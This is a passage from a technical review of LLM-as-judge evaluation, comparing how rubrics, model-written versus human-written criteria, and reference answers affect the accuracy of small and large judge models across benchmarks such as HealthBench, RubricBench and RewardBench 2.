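To test judges directly, Gunjal and colleagues built 3,027 pairs of answers to HealthBench questions. Each pair contained an ideal answer that clinicians had approved and a version that o3 had altered to make it worse, for example by removing a safety warning, replacing a specific dose with vague advice or adding outdated information. People checked that each altered answer was worse but still plausible. Judges from 3B to 72B, along with o3-mini, rated every answer from 1 to 10, once with the rubric and once without. A judge was right on a pair if it gave the approved answer the higher rating.

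Rubrics raised accuracy at every size, and the smallest judges gained the most. Scale AI describes accuracy with rubrics as high and stable down to the smallest models, while accuracy with plain ratings falls at that size. If so, a small judge with a rubric comes close even to a large judge with one, which is a stronger result than matching a large judge without one. Scale AI published the accuracies only as a plot, so readers can't calculate a precise recovery ratio.

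Rubrics may help small judges partly by making them spread their ratings out. A judge that gives both answers an 8 fails the test, even if it doesn't prefer the worse one. Vague criteria do not spread ratings out in this way. In Dhole's experiments, also on HealthBench, judges often decided that both answers met general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, which produced many ties.

### Do these rubrics favour the approved answer by construction?

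A rubric written from a reference answer lists that answer's contents. If the reference is the approved answer in the pair, as seems likely here, the rubric nearly describes the correct choice. The worse answer is a copy of the approved one with some content removed or altered, so it will tend to fail the criteria that mention that content. The judge can then find the better answer by reading carefully, with little medical judgement.

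As a control, Gunjal and colleagues also tested rubrics that a model had written without seeing a reference answer. These too beat the plain rating, though by less than the full rubrics did, so the benefit can't come entirely from copying the reference answer into the rubric. The full rubrics may have done better because the reference answer gave away the right choice, or because it improved the medical content of the criteria. One could separate these explanations by using the same rubric to judge a second good answer, written by a different clinician.

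Even the control may slightly favor rubrics. The instructions for making answers worse include damaging their accuracy, completeness, clarity, safety and tone, and a rubric for a medical question usually covers several of these. Real answers can also be worse in ways that nobody thought to put in the rubric.

Dhole's comparison has a similar weakness. Dhole tested several Qwen judges with no rubric, with 5 general criteria, with 37 criteria that many questions share, and with physicians' criteria for the particular question. The question-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy, and the 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric. But the good answers came from physicians, while the bad ones came from a Qwen model that had to follow rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. An answer written to the wrong rubric will do badly on the right one. The test shows that judges can use specific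 criteria, but it probably overstates how much those criteria would help a judge choose between two sensible answers.

### Policies trained with small and large judges

Gunjal and colleagues also trained the same 7B policy with four judges, each with and without rubrics. The table gives the trained policies' scores in per cent. The paper introduces these scores as judge accuracy but then discusses them as a measure of the policies, which makes more sense because a judge choosing between two answers should not score this far below 50%.

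| Judge used in training | Holistic rating with rubric | Plain rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

The 7B judge gained the most. With a rubric, it trained a better policy than the 32B judge did without one, and it came out 0.5 points ahead when both had a rubric. Taken at face value, these results mean the rubric more than made up for the 7B judge's smaller size.

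In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics reduce the variance in scores across judges of different sizes. The evidence for this is weak. The range falls only from 3.4 points with plain ratings to 2.9 with rubrics, and that drop depends entirely on the 7B judge. Among the other three judges, rubrics widen the range from 0.5 points to 2.9.

Oddly, the results with rubrics also don't follow judge size. The 7B judge trained a better policy than the 32B judge, which in turn beat the 14B judge. The table has no error margins, but the reported uncertainties in another HealthBench experiment, from the first version of the paper, reach 1.0 percentage point. If the uncertainty is similar here, the 4.7-point gain for the 7B judge is probably real, while the gains for the 14B and 32B judges could be noise. The results are good evidence that a rubric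 can help a weak judge, but they don't reliably show how the benefit changes with size.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that rubrics help small judges by breaking the evaluation into binary criteria. However, the judges in this table and in the test on answer pairs saw the criteria but gave only an overall rating, not a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The experiments therefore show that seeing the criteria helps, but not whether checking them one by one would help a small judge more.

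### Why separate checks should help a small judge

A checklist should help a small judge, because the judge can check one criterion at a time instead of keeping seven in mind and deciding how much each matters. A program then weighs the results without making arithmetic mistakes. Dhole used a 4B judge for single criteria and notes that a larger model may be needed to judge all the criteria at once.

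Errors on separate checks can also cancel out, but only if the answers differ on enough criteria. Suppose a rubric has seven equally weighted criteria, the better answer meets all of them, and the judge's errors are independent. The table shows how often the judge would pick the better answer, counting a tie as half a correct choice.

| Accuracy on each check | Other answer fails all seven | Other answer fails only one |
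|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 59% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 76% |

When the answers differ on every criterion, the weaker judge is only about 6 points behind, although it is 20 points worse on each check. When they differ on one criterion, it is 17 points behind. It would do better to check only that criterion, which would let it pick the better answer 70% of the time, because its errors on the other six only add noise. A test in which the bad answers fail most of the rubric will therefore make judges of different sizes look more alike than they are on close calls. Real errors are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because a judge that misreads a paragraph may get every criterion about it wrong.

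So a small judge's accuracy on a single check matters a lot, and Xie and colleagues measured it for four Qwen3 models that they had not trained as judges. The figures for PointRubric, their set of general questions, are accuracies weighted by the importance of the criteria, and those for a set built from Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics are macro-F1 scores. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both sets. "Written" means that the judge writes its verdict, and "probability" means that a program compares the probabilities the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No".

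| Judge | PointRubric, written | PointRubric, probability | Science, written | Science, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37.0 | 58.2 | 41.3 | 43.3 |
| 1.7B | 51.8 | 76.6 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| 4B | 79.0 | 89.3 | 49.6 | 73.8 |
| 8B | 88.8 | 90.7 | 60.9 | 75.6 |

Splitting the task does not make it easy for the smallest models. The 0.6B judge's 37.0% probably reflects some trouble with the format as well as poor judgement, since the researchers treated unreadable verdicts as invalid. Reading off the probabilities avoids that problem and narrows the gap between 0.6B and 8B on PointRubric from 52 points to 33. From 4B to 8B it almost disappears. On the science rubrics, the 1.7B judge still does little better than the 0.6B one with either method. (Training a probe on the judge's internal states works much better at these sizes.)

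Results on answer pairs agree with this. In *EvoLM* (2026), Qwen3 judges applied rubrics written by an 8B model. From the 0.6B judge to the 14B judge, accuracy rose from 34.0% to 62.3% on JudgeBench and from 22.1% to 67.6% on RewardBench 2. Guessing gives about 25% on most of RewardBench 2, so the rubrics were no use to the 0.6B judge there. Even with rubrics, the gap between small and large judges remained large, unlike in the test on altered medical answers, where results barely changed with judge size.

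It is less clear that checking criteria separately is better than judging them together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares the two methods on several datasets. Accuracy clearly differed in only four combinations of judge and dataset. The judges included Gemini and DeepSeek models, so very small judges may still need to check one criterion at a time.

The information in a rubric may matter more than its division into parts. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The rubrics included the official answer where one existed. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same marks.

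Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. Agreement stayed about the same when judges had the official answer but not the detailed criteria (0.880 before and 0.888 after). It fell to 0.628 when the official answer was removed. Scores also rose, and judges using less reasoning effort moved further from the marks given with the full rubric. Lin's explanation is that judges without the official answer have to solve the question themselves before they can grade it. Removing it hardly affected one maths question and one civics question that the judges could work out, but they largely lost the ability to distinguish between answers on questions that they could only check against the official answer.

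This fits the idea that a rubric helps mainly by supplying information the judge lacks. But Lin measured whether the judges agreed with each other, and no human marked the answers. The cheaper judges were also capable commercial models, and Lin points out that the experiment doesn't show how far the result extends to less capable ones.

Separate checks have costs of their own:

- The judge can't penalise a serious fault that no criterion mentions.
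- A yes or no discards degrees of quality, so a barely adequate explanation earns as much as an excellent one.
- Overlapping criteria count the same thing twice. Dhole found that model-written rubrics often reward an answer for recommending a transfer to hospital and also penalise it for failing to do so.
- The number of judge calls multiplies. Gunjal and colleagues' policy wrote 16 answers per question, which takes 16 calls with holistic ratings and about 120 with separate checks of 7.5 criteria.

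### Open Rubric System: accuracy against computing cost

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, avoid some of these losses by writing a new rubric for each pair of answers. Their system, OpenRS, starts from a general text about how to write and weight criteria, which they call a meta-rubric. The judge first lists the important differences between the two answers, then writes weighted criteria that address those differences. For each criterion it gives a verdict v from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program combines the verdicts:

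s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and verdicts of +1, −2 and 0, the first answer gets (5 − 6 + 0)/10 = −0.1 and narrowly loses. It is better on the most important criterion but much worse on the second. A yes-or-no check could not record that difference in degree. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the program labels contradictory results "Same".

Jia and colleagues did not train any of the judges. The table shows four of the six models they tested. Two of the Qwen3 models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they need less compute than their total size suggests.

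| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Human votes (Chinese) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3 30B (3B active) | 83.7 | 78.4 | 91.1 | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 85.7 | 76.6 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3 235B (22B active) | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |

On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the 8B judge scores within about 2 points of the 235B judge, and Jia and colleagues say it essentially matches the larger model. The "Same" verdicts, given when a judge contradicts itself, cast doubt on this. On RM-Bench, the 8B judge contradicted itself on 15.1% of pairs and the 235B judge on 7.4%. The 8B judge's accuracy and "Same" rate add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figures can't count "Same" verdicts as errors. If the figures exclude those verdicts, the 8B judge was consistent and correct on about 78% of all pairs and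 the 235B judge on 86%, a gap of 8 points instead of 0.6.

The gap between the 8B and 235B judges on RewardBench 2 is wide, and it may be wider than reported, because the 8B judge's six category scores average 71.1%, not the printed 75.1%. Jia and colleagues trace the gap mainly to questions with precise instructions, such as exact formatting demands, where the 8B judge scored 26.9% and the 235B judge 73.5%. But the 8B judge was also 33 points behind on whether answers stay on topic and 17 points behind on factual accuracy, though the two were about equal on maths. Writing its own criteria evidently doesn't give a small judge facts it lacks or the ability to check every detail of an instruction.

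Jia and colleagues did not run the same judges without rubrics, so a recovery ratio can't be calculated from these results either. Their closest comparison is between OpenRS and the trained Skywork reward model, both built on Qwen3 8B. OpenRS averages 82.6% and Skywork 77.6%. OpenRS scored higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench and lower on the other two tests. It also had the advantage of being able to write an analysis and answer "Same", which a scalar model can't do.

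The wording of the meta-rubric mattered almost as much as a large change in model size. With the 235B judge, an automated search for better wording raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%, a gain of 5.3 points. Switching from the 30B judge to the 235B one added 7.0 points. The search tested each version on the 235B model, so the final wording may suit that judge better than the smaller ones.

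Jia and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy with the computation it needs. The 235B model was the most accurate overall and needed less computation than the DeepSeek models they tested. The 30B model was also efficient. It uses fewer parameters per token than the 8B model and scored 2.3 points higher on average, though it did slightly worse on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

Judging took a lot of compute when Jia and colleagues trained a 235B policy with OpenRS. The judge alone used 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, compared with 33% for generating the answers. A smaller judge would need less compute, but they ran this experiment only with the 235B judge.

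## Who writes the rubric: human and model-written criteria compared

In most of the experiments so far, the criteria came from physicians, official exam answers, or a model given a reference answer, all of which supplied knowledge the judge lacked. Few questions come with such a source, so developers often have the judge write its own criteria from the question alone. On a test of misleading answer pairs, judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written criteria than with their own.

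### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers selected from existing preference datasets. The questions cover chat, coding, science and maths, precise instructions and safety. A pair qualified if the instruction combined several requirements, if judging the answers required checking their reasoning as well as their conclusions, or if the rejected answer looked better. A rejected answer counted as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred answer, better formatted or more confident in tone.

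Annotators then wrote a rubric for each question, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria. They saw the instruction but neither answer, so they couldn't simply describe the winning answer, which might happen when criteria are derived from a reference answer.

Guessing would score 50% on RubricBench, but many judges score lower. RM-R1's 32B judge scored 44.6%, although it scored 91.4% on RewardBench. Such a low score is a sign that surface features sway the judge, which may still notice some real differences. For example, suppose a judge notices the real difference in 40% of pairs and picks the more polished answer in the rest. It would score 70% if polish were unrelated to quality, but only 40% if the more polished answer were always the worse one. Because of how RubricBench's pairs were selected, guidance probably helps more on them than on ordinary pairs.

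Zhang and colleagues tested seven judges with no rubric, with a rubric each judge wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
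| Qwen3.5 Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge in this comparison and Gemini 3 Flash the stronger one. Neither has a published parameter count, so this compares ability, not size. Without rubrics, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy is 16.2 points lower. The human rubric raises it by 33.2 points, a recovery ratio of 205%, while the rubric it writes itself raises it by 6.5 points, a ratio of 40%. With the human rubric, GPT-4o-mini beats the unguided Gemini 3 Flash by 17 points. When both judges use human rubrics, GPT-4o-mini is still 11.9 points behind and makes 1.8 times as many mistakes, up from 1.4 times without rubrics.

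With the human-written rubric, the other six judges score within a narrow range, from 82.5% to 85.3%, compared with 38.8% to 57.3% without a rubric. DeepSeek v3.2 was the worst judge without a rubric and the second best with the human-written one, so unguided accuracy on this test poorly predicts how well a judge can apply a rubric.

The recovery ratio is much less certain than the remaining gap. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the same pairs with nearly the same prompt. Without a rubric, it scored 56.1%, compared with 40.2% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The cause of this difference is unclear. Zhang and colleagues say their unguided judges answered without reasoning first, but their printed prompt asks for reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.9% without a rubric, only 1.8 points more than GPT-4o-mini. With those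 two scores as the baseline, the same human rubric would give a recovery ratio of 961%. The remaining gap would still be 11.9 points because it depends only on the guided scores.

The two studies also differ on whether writing its own rubric helps a judge. Doing so helped all seven of Zhang and colleagues' judges, by 1.6 to 19 points. Sun and colleagues' five judges averaged 57.3% with their own rubrics and 57.4% without. On three general benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B's own rubrics lowered its average from 87.0% to 78.5%. A judge whose overall impressions are already accurate can do worse when it follows a mediocre rubric.

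### Writing criteria and applying them

A judge that writes its own rubric can fail because it wrote the wrong criteria or because it applied the right ones badly. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues had people and Gemini grade the same 100 pairs using both human-written and model-written rubrics.

| Grader | Human criteria | Gemini's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

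Accuracy changed by about 30 points depending on who wrote the criteria, and by 7 to 9 points depending on who applied them. The smaller difference may be partly chance, since there were only 100 pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that writing criteria is the main bottleneck, and the evidence is good for their stronger judges. GPT-4o-mini also has trouble applying criteria, since it scored 9 to 12 points lower than the others with identical ones. Xie and colleagues tested models on single criteria and found that much smaller judges have even more trouble.

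More computation did not make the model-written rubrics better. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Two rounds of revision took GPT-4o-mini from 46.7% to 45.7% and left Gemini 3 Flash almost unchanged. Adding just two human criteria per question helped more than extra sampling or revision, bringing GPT-4o-mini to 64.5% and Gemini 3 Flash to 75.4%. With up to eight, they scored 72.7% and 85.3%. Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger judge, stayed ahead throughout, by 10.9 points with two human criteria and 12.6 with up to eight.

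### What the generated criteria miss

Zhang and colleagues compared the human criteria with criteria generated by five prompting methods. The methods reproduced 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The researchers call the second figure the hallucination rate. That name is too harsh, because a generated criterion counted as a match only if it checked the same thing with about the same scope. Sensible but broader criteria therefore counted as hallucinations, as did good ones that the annotators had left out.

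Such figures also depend heavily on how a match is defined. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and expert rubrics for medical questions, and its measure of overlap fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 under a stricter definition. Closer overlap also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek v3.2, the method that reproduced the most human criteria led to 53.8% accuracy, while another that reproduced fewer led to 57.8%.

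One of their examples shows how a plausible rubric can reverse a verdict. A user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, "to handle all the cases". That isn't realistic, so the human-written rubric required the answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The model-written rubric required the code to handle every case and added other requirements, such as a particular software library. One answer offered a partial converter and claimed that it was complete, while the other explained the problem and proposed a limited version. The second answer did better under the human-written rubric, but the first did better under the model-written one.

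The same thing happened when a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model-written rubric checked the arithmetic of an answer that had assumed 3%. On safety questions, where the right answer is often a refusal, Gemini 3 Flash wrote criteria for fulfilling the request without considering whether it should be fulfilled. It scored 25.3% with those criteria and 91.3% with human-written ones.

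Model-written criteria may still help detect bad answers. Skalnes and colleagues took answers by GPT-5.6 Terra to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model edit each one until it met every criterion in a generated rubric. Scores on the physicians' rubrics did not improve when Qwen3.8 27B had written the criteria, and improved only slightly when Claude Opus 5 had. When they edited the answers to fail the generated criteria, scores on the physicians' rubrics fell substantially. One explanation is that the generated rubrics cover basic requirements, which a good answer already meets, and leave out what would make it better. Dhole similarly found that generated medical rubrics capture the general intent of the physicians' rubrics but not their detailed clinical criteria.

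### Mistakes with correct criteria

Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong on about 15% of RubricBench pairs. In many of the cases Zhang and colleagues describe, the judge checked the criteria correctly and then ignored the result. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer didn't meet this requirement but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

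Another task called for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge chose an answer with an invented quarterback because it met four of the five criteria, even though using a real one was essential. When both answers met every criterion, a judge made up another to break the tie. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking the binding criteria, which a program could then enforce.

Other mistakes come from the checks themselves. Sun and colleagues examined 42 pairs that GPT-OSS-120B misjudged with both human criteria and their own learned criteria. They attribute 19 to the judge's limits, such as failing to verify that an answer began with a verb or to follow a chemistry calculation. Another 18 were matters of taste, and 5 probably had the wrong label. Verdicts on some single criteria are also open to dispute. In *RubricEval*, a 2026 benchmark of single-criterion verdicts, the labels two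 people agreed on after discussion matched the benchmark's automatic labels in only 85% of 160 cases.

### Training a model to write criteria

A rubric writer that sees only the question has to guess how answers will differ. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues avoid this while collecting training data by showing a model the question with a preferred and a rejected answer, and having it write criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are hard rules taken from the request, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and others are general principles, such as a consistent tone. They keep a rubric only if the same model picks the preferred answer when using it. They then train one Qwen3 8B model to write such rubrics from the question alone, and a second one to judge with them.

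The trained rubric writer and judge averaged 70.1% on ten tests, compared with 57.7% for an untrained Qwen3 8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics. A trained 4B pair reached 68.4%. Liu, Xu and colleagues credit the better rubrics, but they also trained the judge, so the 12.4-point gain doesn't show how much the rubric writing improved. More than half of the gain comes from two categories of RewardBench 2.

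Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, isolated the writer by having GPT-5 mini apply every rubric. On RubricBench, the OpenRubrics writer led to 57.5% accuracy, and the best of three methods using the much stronger GPT-5.1 led to 59.8%. The standard errors are nearly 2 points, so this is no clear advantage. (The figures leave out pairs on which the two answers' scores were within 0.10 of each other.)

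On professional, consumer and medical questions, the rubric writers differed more. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models by the generated rubrics and by expert rubrics. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.43 for their method and 0.17 for OpenRubrics. The comparison favours their method, which is given example answers and sometimes expert material, while the OpenRubrics writer is given only the question. Their method uses the example answers to find criteria that separate a strong model's work from a weak one's, then adds criteria for faults that the draft rubric missed. Two rounds of this raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.43. Revision can therefore help when it draws on real answers, although it did not help Zhang and colleagues' judges, which revised from the question alone.

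Other models trained to write rubrics have done worse. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on RubricBench with criteria from RubricARM, an 8B rubric writer trained on preference data. Its accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 55.2% with no rubric and 59.0% with a rubric it wrote itself. *GenRubric* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.22 between expert rubrics and those of RubricARROW, a similar rubric writer.

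Another option is to reuse old human criteria. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) sorted 917 human rubrics from RubricBench by what each criterion checks, so that a rubric writer can borrow from unrelated topics. For example, if a user asks for two hotel nights within a total budget of $300, the most similar old question may be about a nightly limit, while a restaurant rubric contains the needed check that the total includes mandatory charges. On 230 new questions, the method raised accuracy from 47.1% to 53.3%, which closed 22% of the gap to human rubrics and left a gap of about 22 percentage points.

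Creative writing may be an exception. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a model's revised answers scored the same or slightly higher when it used criteria from a trained 4B writer instead of human-curated criteria. But this measures how well the criteria guide revision, not whether a judge using them picks the better text.

### One model's criteria, another model's verdict

If writing the rubric is harder than applying it, a strong model could write it once and a smaller one could apply it many times. Criteria appear to transfer between models, though few experiments vary the writer and the judge separately. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when judging directly and 71.3% with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 mini. Nearly half of the gain came from one test of following precise instructions, and accuracy on easy chat pairs fell by 10 points.

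*EvoLM* trained an 8B rubric writer together with a 1.7B judge. Qwen3 8B scored 62.4% on RewardBench 2 when it used the trained writer's rubrics, compared with 39.7% when it used rubrics from an untrained, prompted writer. OLMo 3 7B, a judge from another model family, gained only 3.4 points. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) paired a strong judge with a weak writer and tested them on human preferences between images. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with a rubric from an 8B model, and 79.2% with its own. The 8B model's rubric therefore gave about half the improvement that Gemini's own rubric did.

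The largest reported gain for a weak judge comes from Sun and colleagues. They had GPT-OSS-120B study about 36,600 preference pairs and propose criteria that the preferred answer met better than the rejected one. They repeatedly looked for pairs that the current criteria got wrong or only narrowly right, and added criteria to separate those. The result was a bank of 1,024 criteria. A small network selects six for each new question, and the judge compares the two answers on each:

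F = Σ αᵢwᵢΔᵢ

Here αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the question, wᵢ is its general weight, and Δᵢ is the judge's verdict. Δᵢ increases by 1 if answer A passes and B fails, and by another 0.25 if A is the better answer on the criterion. A wins if F is positive. The table gives accuracy on RubricBench in per cent.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Shared bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | 77.4 |
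| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | 82.4 |

GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with human rubrics, so Sun and colleagues say the bank closes all but 0.3 points of the gap between self-written and human criteria. Two of their other results make it doubtful that the bank works like a good human rubric. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when they gave the six selected criteria equal weights, so most of the advantage over self-written rubrics comes from the learned weights rather than the wording of the criteria. A single selected criterion was also enough to reach 81.5%.

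The network also chose criteria from code, science or maths only 34 times in about 45,700 selections, although nearly half of the RubricBench questions are about those fields. It is hard to see how a judge could pick the better program 83% of the time by checking its substance against general criteria.

The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the weights may still reflect what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to prefer, such as short answers that stick to the request. The bank raised GPT-OSS-120B's average on the three general benchmarks by only 0.2 points.

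The bank and the human rubrics led to different verdicts on 27% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one case, the human criteria favoured a long email full of topics the user hadn't asked for. The bank's criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions when the user had asked for a finished text.

The two GPT-OSS models allow a comparison of sizes within one family. The 20B and 120B judges were level without a rubric, but the larger one was 5.4 points ahead when both used the same criteria and weights. In this comparison, shared guidance opened a gap between the small and the large judge, though GPT-OSS-120B may have had an advantage because it had helped to build the rubric bank.

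## Reference answers and other information only the judge sees

A rubric written from a reference answer contains only part of that answer, so developers can also show the judge the whole answer. This can matter more than a large difference in model size. With good reference answers, a 7B judge graded maths and finance answers more accurately than GPT-4o did with references it had written itself. Large judges also benefit from references, and are usually still more accurate than small ones when both have them.

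### From solving to comparing

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) worked with finance experts to write 160 questions with worked solutions. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April, paying $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to explain how the lease affects the company's accounts to 31 December. Without the solution, a judge has to identify the rule that lets companies spread the cost of low-value leases evenly, then work out the yearly cost ($10,500), take nine months of it ($7,875) and subtract the $3,000 already paid, which leaves $4,875 owing. A judge given the solution can check whether the answer contains these steps and figures.

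Comparing an answer with a reference still takes some skill. Under the rules for the human graders, an answer with the right result but a wrong intermediate step is incorrect, a rounding difference is acceptable, and a missing detail matters only if it is crucial. Simple similarity measures handle this badly. When Krumdick and colleagues chose whichever of two answers was more similar to the reference, word-overlap measures reached a kappa of at most 0.28, and embedding models, which compare texts by meaning, at most 0.35.

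A reference answer is one kind of privileged information. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, list five:

- Worked solutions or model answers suit questions with a definite answer.
- Rating guidelines describe what to reward in a particular question or type of question, and also suit open-ended tasks.
- Earlier ratings, ideally with reasons, show the judge how people graded other answers to the same question.
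- Search results supply facts, including recent ones that the judge never saw in training.
- Image descriptions and audio transcripts put into words what the judge might otherwise miss.

A critique by another model is also extra information for the judge, but it can be misleading.

### Judges on questions they can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether judges make their mistakes on questions they answer incorrectly themselves. Six models answered the 160 finance questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 13% without a clear verdict. Five of the models acted as judges, and the table gives their kappa when choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer.

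| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, all three judges did far worse at judging questions they had themselves answered wrongly. A human reference almost removed this gap for Llama and greatly reduced it for GPT-4o, so missing knowledge is probably the main cause, though such questions might also be harder to judge for other reasons. Using a judge's own answer as the reference helped only where that answer was right, and may have hurt where it was wrong.

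The human reference helped Qwen 7B less. It still reached only 0.63 on the questions it had failed, while Llama 70B reached 0.92. Yet both models had correctly answered 46% of the finance questions, which made up most of the test, so Qwen was about as good as Llama at solving those. It seems to be weak at comparing an answer with a solution, and a reference can't make up for that.

### A weak judge with a good reference

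Krumdick and colleagues also had the judges mark single answers as correct or incorrect. These are the kappas, with error margins of about 0.05.

| Judge | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

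The researchers emphasise that Qwen 7B with human references (0.63) beats GPT-4o with its own references (0.52). Measured against GPT-4o without a reference, Qwen's recovery ratio is 170%. More unusually, the gap between the two judges almost closes when both have the human reference, falling from 0.23 to 0.05. With a second set of prompts, it falls to 0.02.

This result reflects GPT-4o's performance as much as Qwen's. GPT-4o was the best judge without a reference, but Llama and Phi-4 overtook it once all of them had one. References narrow Qwen's gap to Llama 70B only from 0.18 to 0.15. A test with a single large judge could therefore have shown the gap narrowing a lot or only a little, depending on the judge.

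The results of the test on pairs are also less favourable to the small judge. Qwen with human references had an F1 score of 0.85, about the same as GPT-4o with its own references (0.86). When GPT-4o also had human references, it scored 0.95, so the gap between the two judges was 0.10, compared with 0.15 without references.

Even so, a good reference helped more than specialised training. Krumdick and colleagues ran five of the top reward models from RewardBench on the same pairs, without references. The best, the 70B INF-ORM, reached a kappa of 0.44. Qwen 7B with a human reference scored higher, even on the questions it couldn't answer itself.

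### When the reference is wrong

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes in grading maths when it had its own solution as a reference. But GPT-4's solutions are often wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers that come with the benchmark's maths and reasoning questions were incorrect or inconsistent. In one, a lost minus sign gives a triangle an area of 0 instead of 3.

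To measure how much bad references hurt judging, the researchers gave the judges deliberately wrong ones. The judges rejected many correct answers, and the researchers conclude that a slightly wrong reference can be worse than none. Completely unrelated references did not have this effect, presumably because the judges detected that those references were useless. The prompt describes the reference as always correct, so a judge that rejects a good answer because it disagrees with a bad reference is following its instructions.

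GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written references when people had first confirmed that they were correct, so a team can save labour by checking model answers instead of writing its own. Checking can miss errors, since one of the finance references misstates a property value given in the question even though at least two people had verified it. The error is too small to change the result.

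Sometimes a judge ignores a wrong reference. When a reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

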